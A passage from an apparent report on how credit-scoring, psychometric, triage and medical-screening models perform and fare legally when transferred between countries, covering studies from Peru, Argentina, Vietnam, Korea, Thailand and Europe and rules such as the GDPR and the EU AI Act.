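The customers all lived in one country and used the same company. If a model's AUC can fall by a tenth of a point or more in a few months, it may fall further in a new country, because paydays, holidays and discount hours all change. In *PDx*, Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) also treat decay as a normal problem for small, short-term digital loans, and propose regularly refitting the model and testing it against rival models on newer data.

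Khan and Blumenstock (2016), in *Machine Learning Across Cultures*, moved phone-based models between countries, but to predict who would use mobile money rather than who would repay a loan. They sampled 30,000 subscribers in each of Ghana, Pakistan and Zambia. The model from Ghana worked well there and poorly in the other two countries. One reason may be that the same kind of entry recorded different behavior in different countries. In Pakistan, shopkeepers who sell phone credit often make the mobile-money transaction for the customer, so an entry in someone's name may show only that they went to a shop. Khan and Blumenstock did not try to adapt the models, and expected a more sophisticated transfer method to do better.

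Commercial lenders went ahead without waiting for such tests. In Kenya, M-Shwari began offering loans in 2012 based on a simple score from mobile-money use. More than 68 other digital credit products followed, and by 2018 about 27% of Kenyans had taken out a digital loan. Tala and Branch, whose apps ask for permission to read data on the borrower's phone, lent in Kenya and later opened in countries including Mexico and India. Their growth shows that a lending business can expand to other countries, but it is little evidence that a Kenyan scoring model works there, because a lender that starts with tiny loans lasting a few weeks soon has local repayment records and can replace its original model.

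### A psychometric test goes from Africa to Latin America

The best evidence on moving a credit model across borders concerns a questionnaire from the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL), a company that grew out of research at Harvard. EFL asked small-business owners about their attitudes, tested their memory and tried to measure their honesty, hoping to learn whether they would be able and willing to repay a loan. According to IDB Invest (2018), part of a regional development bank, EFL tested the tool in several African countries before a Peruvian bank became its first commercial user in Latin America in 2012.

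In *Unlocking SME Finance in Argentina with Psychometrics* (2013), Klinger, Castro and colleagues gave the psychometric test to 255 small firms that already had loans from a public bank in Buenos Aires. Only 21 had fallen at least 30 days behind on repayments, too few to build a local model, so the researchers scored the firms with four unmodified models from other countries.

| Model built in | Typical monthly sales of firms there | Average loan there | AUC in Argentina |
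|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Under $1,000 | $3,000 | 0.53 |
| Kenya | $1,000–10,000 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Nigeria | $10,000–100,000 | $22,000 | 0.62 |
| South Africa | $10,000–100,000 | $150,000 | 0.70 |

The Argentine firms typically sold between $100,000 and $1 million a month and borrowed $50,000. The model from Peru, the only other Latin American country, barely beat chance, while the models from countries with larger firms did better. A lender choosing a foreign model might therefore do well to put similar customers ahead of a similar culture. However, this pattern rests on only 21 late payers, which by a standard formula gives each AUC a margin of error of about ±0.13. The South African model probably beat chance, but it may have led the others by luck. EFL also helped run the study.

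The researchers found clear national differences in personality scores, but argued that these need not matter. They compared the scores to height, which also varies on average between populations, though tall people are better at basketball everywhere. This is a reasonable argument for using the scores to rank applicants within a country, but it doesn't justify applying a cut-off score set in another country.

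Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte ran a similar test on the Peruvian microborrowers, using one model built on data from Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria. Its AUC was 0.66 on the African data. In Peru the result depended on what counted as default.

| Days behind | Late with this lender | AUC | Late with any provider | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 35 of 275 | 0.56 | 101 of 254 | 0.58 |
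| 60 or more | 9 of 275 | 0.58 | 42 of 254 | 0.59 |
| 90 or more | 7 of 275 | 0.53 | 29 of 254 | 0.60 |

The model kept some of its predictive power, perhaps half of its advantage over chance. A model fitted to the Peruvian borrowers themselves reached 0.70, but the researchers warned that with 66 possible inputs and so few people, noise alone could have produced that figure.

These two studies, both from 2013, are the main direct tests of a repayment model in a country it was not built for. More recent work on credit models, including PDx, is mostly about changes over time. When American pretrial scores were moved between courts, their AUCs for missed hearings were between 0.60 and 0.73, so these results don't suggest that credit models transfer better than pretrial scores, despite Kahn-Freund's expectation.

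Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi were the first researchers outside EFL to study the test. From March 2012, Peru's fifth-largest bank gave it to 1,993 business owners who applied for loans averaging $3,855. The bank approved anyone who passed either the test or its usual credit check, so the researchers could see how borrowers repaid when the two disagreed. The test scores came from a model built on pooled African data.

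Among people with a credit history who had passed the usual check, 14.5% of those who also passed the test were more than 90 days late at some point in the next year, compared with 23.1% of those who failed it. The African model therefore added useful information to a Peruvian credit file, but it could not replace one, because applicants with a bad credit history who passed the test did much worse than the bank's other customers.

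Among people without a credit history who had passed the usual check, the test did not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Those without a history whom the usual check rejected but the test accepted showed no statistically detectable sign of repaying worse than other borrowers, and the study concludes that banks can lend to such people without adding risk. But *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Screening and Access to Credit*, a longer version of the study, shows that this group had only 16 people, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more.

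The longer version also shows the effect of local data. Once the Peruvian bank had enough repayment records, EFL gave them more weight in the model and rescored all applicants. Among those who had passed the credit check and borrowed elsewhere, the gap in poor repayment between people who failed the test and people who passed it grew from 5.2 to 11.7 percentage points. About 40% of all applicants would have received a different result from the new model.

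By 2015 EFL Global was advertising predictive power "across 27 different geographies", with charts in which the worst-scoring borrowers defaulted two to four times as often as the best. These were the vendor's own figures, and they don't show how much it changed the model for each place. According to LenddoEFL's *Case study*, the company did change the test for Ethiopia, translating it into Amharic and adding more pictures and interactive exercises.

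### Gender under three legal regimes

A model that predicts well abroad may still use an input that the law there forbids. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used a large public dataset from a global online lender to simulate how different rules would affect one lender's model.

| Legal regime | May the lender record gender? | May the model use it? | Can the lender check its results by gender? |
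|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and use allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Collection allowed, use barred | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collection barred | No | No | Only by guessing gender |

The United States broadly follows the third approach, in which the lender doesn't know the applicant's gender, for consumer loans other than mortgages. Kelley and colleagues found that excluding gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit.

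Suppose, for example, that among applicants with the same income and job, 8% of women and 14% of men default, and that 30% of past borrowers were women. A model that doesn't use gender predicts the average risk for everyone, 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 14% = 12.2%. If the lender accepts risks of up to 10%, it refuses all the women, although it would have made money on them. If it accepts risks of up to 13%, it also lends to the men, whose 14% risk is above its limit.

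This explains most of the effect in simple statistical models. In machine-learning models, which can partly infer gender from other inputs, Kelley and colleagues traced the problem to how developers build and select those inputs when gender is missing. These models were still less discriminatory and more profitable than the simple ones. Several remedies helped, such as balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data. Lenders barred by law from collecting gender can estimate it from other information, which reduced discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy.

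A simulation with one lender's data can't show that every country would get the same result. If women in some market defaulted more often than men with similar files, leaving gender out would favor them. But data from real loans gives the simulation's result some support. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel, 2025) examined about 80,000 loans from an American online lender whose model excluded gender and race, and found that the model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding both characteristics would have corrected the errors, although many people would consider using them unfair.

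A lender that takes a model from the first regime to the third must therefore delete the gender column and refit the model. The refitted model may treat women worse, and the lender will no longer have the gender data it would need to notice. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, argues that lawmakers should let lenders collect this data responsibly. Applicants would then have to trust lenders to use it only as promised.

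### Refusals that a lender must explain

American law lets lenders automate refusals but requires reasons for them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. Writing that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau and disclose the score it used.

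In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculated scores automatically but left lending decisions to banks, so it was unclear whether the rule covered its scores. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with poor scores.

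The GDPR generally prohibits lenders from making credit decisions solely by automated means. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, allowed by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the applicant's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, applicants can ask for a human to review the decision.

Suppose two German banks buy the same score from a foreign company. One refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, so the company's scoring falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. At the other, loan officers read payslips and often approve people with low scores, so Article 22 may not apply. The company therefore has to know how each bank uses the score to work out its legal position.

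In the second case, described in SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated rating by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She wanted to know how the agency had rated her. The CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she could understand. For instance, it could tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula would not be enough, according to a summary on Mondaq. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

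| Law | Restriction on automation | What the applicant receives | What a lender needs from a foreign score provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action rules | None in these rules | Specific main reasons for the refusal | Reasons for each score, in terms the applicant will recognize |
| SCHUFA ruling | Prohibited in principle if the score largely decides the case | A human review, under the contract and consent exceptions | A valid exception, or staff who really do weigh other evidence |
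| Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | None beyond Article 22 | On request, an intelligible account of how the agency used their data | An explanation the agency can give the applicant, and will show to a court if it claims secrecy |

Some foreign scores would be hard to use under any of these rules. To protect privacy, Björkegren and Grissen suggest giving lenders a single number instead of the details of a person's phone use. An American bank could not write a lawful refusal from that number alone. Klinger, Khwaja and LaMonte argue that a psychometric test works only if the best answers and their weights stay secret, because applicants would otherwise learn what to say. If a lender truthfully explained a refusal by saying "you agreed that you only trust people you know well", the next applicant would learn to disagree. In Europe, the EU AI Act also sets standards for the data behind credit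 models.

### More credit, and for whom

Companies that export scoring tools usually promise to widen access to credit, and evidence from Peru gives this promise some support. In a follow-up study, *¿Es el scoring crediticio basado en herramientas psicométricas un método de selección*, Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues found that the psychometric test made small businesses more likely to obtain credit. The effect was largest for owners without a credit history, and they were no more likely to default. The researchers still advise banks to use a credit history when one exists.

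However, a low default rate does not show that borrowers were better off, because people can repay one loan by taking another or by cutting back on food. Among the Peruvian microborrowers, three times as many were late with some provider as were late with the microlender, so a lender that looks only at its own records can miss most of the borrowers who are behind. Some of these delays were trivial, and no foreign score had caused them, because the lender had approved these people by its usual methods. Finding out whether imported scoring pushes people too deeply into debt requires data on all their loans and on how they live, and studies of predictive accuracy rarely collect either.

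Approval by one lender can also lead to debt elsewhere. Some applicants without a credit history took the Peruvian bank's approval letter to a competitor that paid out faster or offered other terms. A first loan can also make later borrowing harder instead of easier. The South American phone company reported customers to the credit bureau once they were 15 days late. About 780 people defaulted, and for those who had no credit file before, the first item on it was an unpaid phone bill.

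Phone records are less useful for scoring people who rarely use a phone. The phone company chose customers who spent more on calls than the average user, and when Björkegren and Grissen simulated lighter use, predictions began to worsen once spending fell to about $1 a month. A psychometric test can score people who hardly use a phone, but it makes many mistakes. If the bank in Buenos Aires had used the South African model to refuse the lowest-scoring third of its client firms, 19.2% of those refused would have been late payers, compared with 4.9% of those kept. That difference is useful to the bank, but about four in five of the refused firms had paid on time.

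## How do medical triage models perform in hospitals abroad?

Triage means deciding which patients need care first. A triage model seems better suited to use abroad than a model that scores defendants or borrowers, because many of its inputs are measurements of the body. A pulse of 120 means much the same in Hanoi as in Birmingham, and outcomes such as death are rarely in dispute. But hospitals differ in which patients reach them, which tests they run and what care they can offer patients with high scores.

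### British COVID-19 models in two Vietnamese hospitals

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) took models from Britain to Vietnam. The models estimate whether a newly arrived patient has COVID-19. An earlier version had proved useful at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford because it gave a result almost seven hours sooner than PCR, the standard laboratory test. It also correctly ruled out the disease in 58.5% of the uninfected patients whom doctors had first treated as suspected cases.

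The researchers trained the models on records from Oxford's hospitals, using 701 patients who tested positive for COVID-19 in the first wave and 114,957 visits from before the pandemic, when nobody could have had the disease. They matched each infected patient with 20 uninfected ones of similar age, so about 5% of the training cases had COVID-19. They then tested the models on 72,223 other patients at four British hospital groups and 3,431 patients at two tropical disease hospitals, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

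The earlier British models used vital signs and many blood test results. The Vietnamese database had only 14 of these inputs. It lacked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and the counts of two types of white blood cell that had strongly influenced the British predictions. The researchers therefore built new versions using the 14 shared inputs. On British patients, the new versions had AUCs of 0.757 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 to 0.894 for the earlier models. In Vietnam, the best version, a small neural network, had an AUC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, which is close to chance.

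In practice, the model's results were worse than a reader would expect from these figures. The researchers had set the threshold to detect about 85% of infected patients. In Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged almost everyone, so it detected 91% of infected patients but cleared only 14% of uninfected ones. Of the hospital's 1,360 infected and 460 uninfected patients, it cleared about 190, and about 125 of those had COVID-19. In the British hospitals, fewer than 6% of the patients it cleared were infected. In Hanoi, about two-thirds of patients had the disease whether the model flagged them or cleared them, so its answer gave doctors no information about who was infected. A doctor who trusted an all-clear in either Vietnamese hospital could have put an infectious patient in an open ward.

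### How much of the fall came from the move?

Part of the loss came from reducing the inputs to 14, which lowered the AUC in Britain by about 0.08. The researchers estimated each Vietnamese patient's missing test results by blending those of the most similar British patients. This raised the AUC in Vietnam only to 0.590 and 0.522. But British patients' results are a poor guide to a Vietnamese patient's blood values, so the experiment doesn't show how much the real tests would have helped.

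The patients also differed. The British data covered people admitted through emergency departments, of whom 4% to 12% had COVID-19. The Vietnamese data came from intensive care units in hospitals that received severe COVID-19 cases, where 75% and 65% of patients had it. Ranking was harder in the Vietnamese units because uninfected patients there probably had another serious infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which can look much like COVID-19 in blood tests and vital signs. An uninfected patient in a British emergency department might have a broken leg instead. A higher base rate alone would not have hurt the ranking, just as it left the AUC unchanged in the two invented courts.

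Yang and colleagues trained new models in each Vietnamese hospital to find out how hard the task was. They used the earliest 20% of patients for training, only about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi, and another 20% to set the threshold. They also fine-tuned the British network by continuing its training on the same local patients.

| Model, using the 14 shared inputs | AUC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUC in Hanoi |
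|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| British model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| British model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

No model in Vietnam came close to the British results, even with local training. The British data still helped in Ho Chi Minh City, where the fine-tuned model clearly outperformed the one trained only on local data. In Hanoi, fine-tuning on local patients did no better than training a model from scratch.

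In Ho Chi Minh City, the AUC was about 0.29 lower than that of the full British models at home. Missing inputs account for about 0.08 of this fall. Fine-tuning recovered 0.13, which is a fair estimate of the loss caused by the mismatch between the British model and the local patients. The remaining 0.08 was probably lost because the task was harder. In Hanoi, the best local result recovered about 0.15 of a total fall of 0.35. On these figures, using a model from elsewhere explains less than half of the fall in each city, but the true share could be larger, because a model trained on thousands of local patients might have done better.

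Even that share can't be attributed to the move from Britain to Vietnam alone, because the models also moved from general emergency departments to specialist intensive care units. A test in a British infectious-disease unit or a general Vietnamese emergency department would have helped to separate the two changes, but the study included neither.

Some of the mismatch may also have come from simple errors in the records. The lowest hemoglobin value in the Vietnamese data was 11 grams per liter, which is barely compatible with life. Eleven grams per deciliter would be quite normal, so someone may have entered the value in the wrong unit. The researchers kept such values because they wanted to test the models on real records.

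Fine-tuning didn't make the tool ready for use either. The fine-tuned models ruled out infection in only 33% to 42% of uninfected patients. Doctors in these hospitals also usually knew the diagnosis by the time patients reached intensive care. A model would be more useful when patients first arrive, but the study didn't test it on the broader mix of people seen at that stage.

### A Singaporean score in Seoul

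A much simpler tool, the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), did well in another country. Xie, Ong and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool*. They built it from about 281,000 emergency admissions to Singapore General Hospital. They used machine learning to choose the inputs and set the points, but a nurse can add up the points by hand. The version that predicts death within 30 days uses six inputs.

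| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 30: 0; 30–49: 8; 50–79: 14; 80 or over: 19 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 60–69: 0; under 60: 1; 70–94: 2; 95–109: 6; 110 or more: 9 |
| Breaths per minute | 16–19: 0; 20 or more: 6; under 16: 8 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 or more: 0; 115–149: 2; 100–114: 5; under 100: 8 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 50–94: 0; 95 or more: 2; under 50: 3 |
| Cancer | None: 0; local tumor, leukemia or lymphoma: 6; metastatic: 14 |

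A 70-year-old without cancer who has a pulse of 100, a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 105 over 60 gets 14 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 31 points. Most patients in Singapore scored between 16 and 24.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2022) applied the score to 285,523 emergency visits at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul in *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)*. In Singapore, its AUC was 0.823 for death within 30 days and 0.810 for death in the hospital. In Seoul, both AUCs were about 0.8, though the exact figures differ slightly between the paper's abstract and its main table. The predicted risks also matched the observed death rates well.

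About 41% of the patients in Seoul had a history of cancer, compared with about 18% in Singapore. Several things may explain why SERP still worked despite this difference. Both hospitals routinely record its six inputs and know which patients died. The score also has few components that could be wrong, and old age, a fast pulse and low blood pressure are bad signs in any hospital.

The comparison may slightly overstate how well SERP performed in Korea, though. The Singapore study included only admitted patients, whereas the Korean study included all adult emergency patients, many of whom were never seriously ill. A dying patient is easier to rank above someone with a sprained wrist than above another inpatient, so similar AUCs could hide some loss of performance. Some of SERP's developers also took part in the Korean study, which used old records from one hospital.

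SERP predicted deaths in the hospital better than the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, which staff there already used. When each tool's threshold was set to clear 70% of the patients who survived their stay, SERP flagged 79% of those who died in the hospital and the Korean scale flagged 52%. But the Korean scale is meant to show how soon someone needs attention, not who will die within a month. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and will probably go home the same day. A hospital that replaced its scale with SERP could make that patient wait.

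A published comparison of triage tools may not hold in another country. Two older general scores ranked in opposite order in Singapore and Seoul. For 30-day deaths in Singapore, the National Early Warning Score had an AUC of 0.711 and the Modified Early Warning Score 0.663. In Seoul, the National score had an AUC of 0.643 and the Modified score 0.797, which was as good as SERP. A Korean hospital that relied on the Singapore comparison would have picked the weaker of the two.

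Scores can also work well when moved between hospitals in one country. In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) used SERP's method to build a separate score for death within two days at each of three Korean hospitals, then tested each score at the other two. The points differed widely, with an unconscious patient getting 13 on one hospital's score and 40 on another's. Yet the AUCs at the other hospitals were between 0.885 and 0.930, about as good as where the scores were built. The hospitals had first converted their records to a shared format, which removed one common source of problems.

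A triage model's performance probably also depends on which outcome it predicts. DeHollander, Karwan and Casucci (2025), in *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies*, cite a triage score that predicted hospital admission with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.93 at different sites of a single health system. Admission, unlike death, also depends on whether the hospital has free beds.

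Although triage models have had good results abroad, all of Singapore's emergency departments still sorted patients with a national four-level scale in early 2025, according to *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*, which uses SERP as a case study.

### A South African model in Britain and Sudan

The models in Vietnam came from a richer country, but a model can also lose accuracy when it moves from a poorer country to a richer one. Fuller, Hasan and colleagues (2023), in *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, used data from 282,051 emergency patients with suspected COVID-19 in the Western Cape, South Africa. Their model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care or help with breathing within 30 days. They then tested it on local patients from the later Omicron wave, British patients from 2020 and patients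 at two referral hospitals in Khartoum, Sudan. They had previously built a simpler statistical model from the same South African data.

| Patients | Share with the outcome | AUC | Average predicted risk divided by observed risk | AUC of the simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape, before Omicron | 4.0% | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Western Cape, Omicron wave | 2.0% | 0.84 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 22.1% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
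| Sudan | 35.7% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Even within the Western Cape, the model became less accurate after a few months and a new variant. It still ranked patients well but overestimated their risk by about 70%. Abroad it underestimated risk, which is more dangerous when a doctor is deciding whom to send home. Fuller and colleagues considered a cut-off of 8% for hospital admission in the Western Cape. A British patient with a predicted risk of 7% would have fallen below it, but the model's British predictions were on average about a third too low, so the patient's actual risk may have been above 8%.

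The simpler model's performance fell less in Britain, where it did better than the more complex one, possibly because the complex model had learned peculiarities of the South African records. This explanation would fit SERP's success with six inputs. But in Sudan, the simpler model did barely better than chance.

Several problems affected the results in Sudan. The records had no information on temperature, weakened immunity or level of consciousness, and consciousness was among the model's most important inputs. The main analysis left out about half the patients because their records were incomplete. The referral hospitals may also have received more severe cases. The outcome differed slightly too, because the Sudanese data counted admission to a high-dependency unit as well as intensive care. There was no model trained on Sudanese patients for comparison, so we cannot break down the loss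 in performance as we can for Vietnam.

A European model for older intensive care patients performed well abroad. Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, trained it on 2,858 Europeans aged 70 or over and tested it on 616 patients in Asia, Africa and the Americas. Its AUC for death in intensive care was 0.89. When the researchers left France out of the training data and tested the model there, the AUC was only 0.82, so the model appears to have worked better on other continents than in a European country left out of its training.

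The study had unusually good conditions, because all the hospitals filled in the same electronic form and all the patients were old, had confirmed COVID-19 and were already in intensive care. The model's inputs also included treatments that patients received during their stay. Outside Europe, 82% of those who died had been on a ventilator, compared with 24% of survivors. In Europe, the figures were 89% and 62%. Ventilator use was therefore a much stronger predictor of death outside Europe, which makes the high AUC less surprising. It also limits the model's use for triage, because a nurse at the entrance doesn't yet know who will need a ventilator.

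### Eye screening in Thai clinics

All these studies ran models on stored records, so none was affected by slow connections or by patients who couldn't come back on another day. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, ran into both problems in Thailand. Thai nurses photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and specialists elsewhere examine the pictures. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that there are 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Half the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live at least 100 kilometers from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors typically practice.

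Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Before the system arrived, nurses often emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking photographs in one batch and waited another week or two for an answer. The new system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. Nurses also hoped it would back up their readings in front of doctors, who one nurse said "don't believe us."

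The system did not assess photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were working quickly, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each picture, and a slow connection at one clinic limited staff to screening ten patients in the first two hours.

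Rejecting a photograph may not lower a system's reported accuracy, but it can lower the number of people whose disease a clinic finds. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous form of the disease and the system rejects the photographs of 20. If it detects 91% of the other 80, it finds about 73. If half of the 20 then travel to a specialist, the total rises to about 83. Better cameras or free transport to the specialist could therefore help these patients more than a better model.

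The designers had a sensible reason for the quality limit, since a guess from a blurred image could miss a serious case. But the right limit depends on what happens to people whose images fail. In a city hospital, a specialist can examine those patients the same afternoon. Beede and colleagues did their interviews alongside a trial of the system's accuracy, which let them see problems they would have missed from the accuracy figures alone.

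*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that analyzed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and it raised false alarms about as often. However, the trial excluded people whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph. It also referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including people with unreadable images or poor vision as well as those with signs of disease, and screening can save a patient's sight only if the patient then reaches treatment.

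The same system has also done well in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 the system had screened. It detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classed 96.4% of the other patients as not severe. It rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers counted none as clinically important misses. The sample was drawn after the system was in regular use, so the result is better evidence about daily practice than a test before launch would be.

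Success with one eye-screening system doesn't carry over to others. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several systems in India, which detected from 60% to 98% of cases. The system with the best overall accuracy still missed almost a third of cases. But *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of six published studies in low- and middle-income countries, found consistently high accuracy. A health ministry that read only the review might expect too much from whichever system it bought.

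Google now licenses its model to companies in both countries. In October 2024, it announced that its partners aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. About 1 million of these are planned for Thailand, where 6 million people have diabetes, according to Google (2025). That is 100,000 screenings a year, or about 3% of the number needed to meet the country's goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes annually. The program could still matter a great deal in districts without an eye doctor, but nurses and specialists will continue to do most of the screening.

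### Watson for Oncology and the problem of agreement

Specialists can confirm the disease Google's system looks for by examining a photograph, but there was no comparable standard for checking the cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended. IBM developed Watson with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists trained it in their own approach to treatment. Hospitals in Asia then used it for patients who had different insurance and access to different drugs, and whose doctors followed different guidelines.

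Researchers usually judged the system by concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the treatment that local doctors chose. Yang and colleagues cite one such study, carried out in China by Zhou and colleagues in 2019, as evidence that models perform worse outside the place their training data came from. But low concordance proves this only if the local doctors chose the right treatment.

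Suppose two drugs work equally well against a certain cancer. Doctors in New York prescribe the first, and doctors in Beijing prescribe the second, which costs less and has fewer side effects for their patients. Watson's advice to use the first drug would almost never match the Beijing doctors' choice, though neither side is making a medical mistake. If the first drug were better, the same low agreement would mean that Watson could improve care in Beijing. High agreement is just as ambiguous, since it may show that the advice is sound, that both hospitals share an outdated habit, or that the local doctors saw the recommendation before they decided.

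Agreement also varies with the disease for reasons unrelated to the software. Almost any competent system will agree with almost any competent doctor when international guidelines leave only one reasonable treatment, but when several are acceptable, agreement mostly reflects how similar the two hospitals' preferences are. An average over all cancers therefore depends heavily on which patients a study includes.

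IBM eventually gave up on its Watson health business. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* describes how IBM invested millions of dollars in a project that was neither practical nor flexible enough at scale, then sold it in parts. A fairer test of the cancer advice would have compared how long and how well patients lived when their doctors worked with and without the system. Even with those results, a treatment that adds two months of life but costs a family its savings could be the right recommendation in one country and the wrong one in another.

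## When does an accurate tool conflict with local law or values?

Some disagreements about a decision tool, such as those over the choice of a costly cancer drug, would remain even if its predictions were perfect. They concern the purpose of a prediction, the facts a model may use, the order in which people get help, and the reasons and authority behind a decision.

### Predicting crime from a profile alone

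Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personal traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban applies regardless of how accurate the predictions are. *Recital 42*, in the act's preamble, links the ban to the presumption of innocence and gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of traits. The police therefore may not use AI to predict a theft from someone's debts and car alone, although a bank may use the same person's debts to predict a default.

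The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the Commission's guidelines, shows that the ban is narrower than it sounds.

| Use | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Police score residents by age, address and debts to find future burglars | Banned |
| Software helps an officer assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime | Allowed, as a high-risk system |
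| A map shows where burglaries are likely, without profiling individuals | Outside the ban |
| An agency predicts administrative offenses, which are not crimes | Outside the ban |
| A bank profiles customers because money-laundering law requires it | The ban may apply |
| A security service uses a system only for national security | Outside the whole act |

High-risk systems must meet other requirements, including human oversight. A police force can't use the word "solely" to escape the ban by adding one token fact to a profile, because the guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. National law mostly determines what counts as a crime, so the same prediction could fall under the ban in one member state and outside it in another, although the EU's Court of Justice can review how a state classifies an offense.

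A European court could probably use a tool like the PSA, the American pretrial score, because staff apply it to people the police have already arrested, it counts convictions and missed hearings, and a judge makes the decision. A formula with nine inputs may not even count as an AI system. The same formula would be much harder to defend if the police ran it on everyone with an old conviction to choose whom to watch.

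Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, describe how London police could list someone on the Gangs Matrix as a potential gang member based on "reliable" intelligence from more than one source. That intelligence could include being seen with a listed person or sharing social media posts about a gang, and some of those listed had no convictions. Britain is outside the EU, but a similar list in a member state would raise the question of whether such intelligence is a verifiable fact about a crime or just a profile of someone's friends.

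A tool can have a lawful purpose and still be inaccurate. The Dutch probation service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year to score people's risk of reoffending. Researchers originally built the tool on Swedish prison records. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Better data might fix OxRec, but a profile that the law bans would still be unlawful with better data.

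### A race adjustment for kidneys

Laws and professional rules can also restrict what information about a person a model can use, as Ewert's case and the rules on gender in lending showed. In medicine, the best-documented dispute is over formulas for estimating kidney function.

Measuring directly how fast the kidneys filter blood takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. The result is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size, and a value below 60 indicates impaired kidneys. American studies found that Black participants had a higher measured GFR than other people with the same creatinine level. Two widely used formulas therefore multiply the estimate for Black patients, by 1.212 in one called MDRD and by 1.159 in CKD-EPI, which dates from 2009. For a man with more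 than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter of blood, the 2009 formula is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 gets an estimate of 54, below the cutoff, if the clinic records him as white. If the clinic records him as Black, the race factor raises the estimate from the same blood sample to 62, which is above the cutoff.

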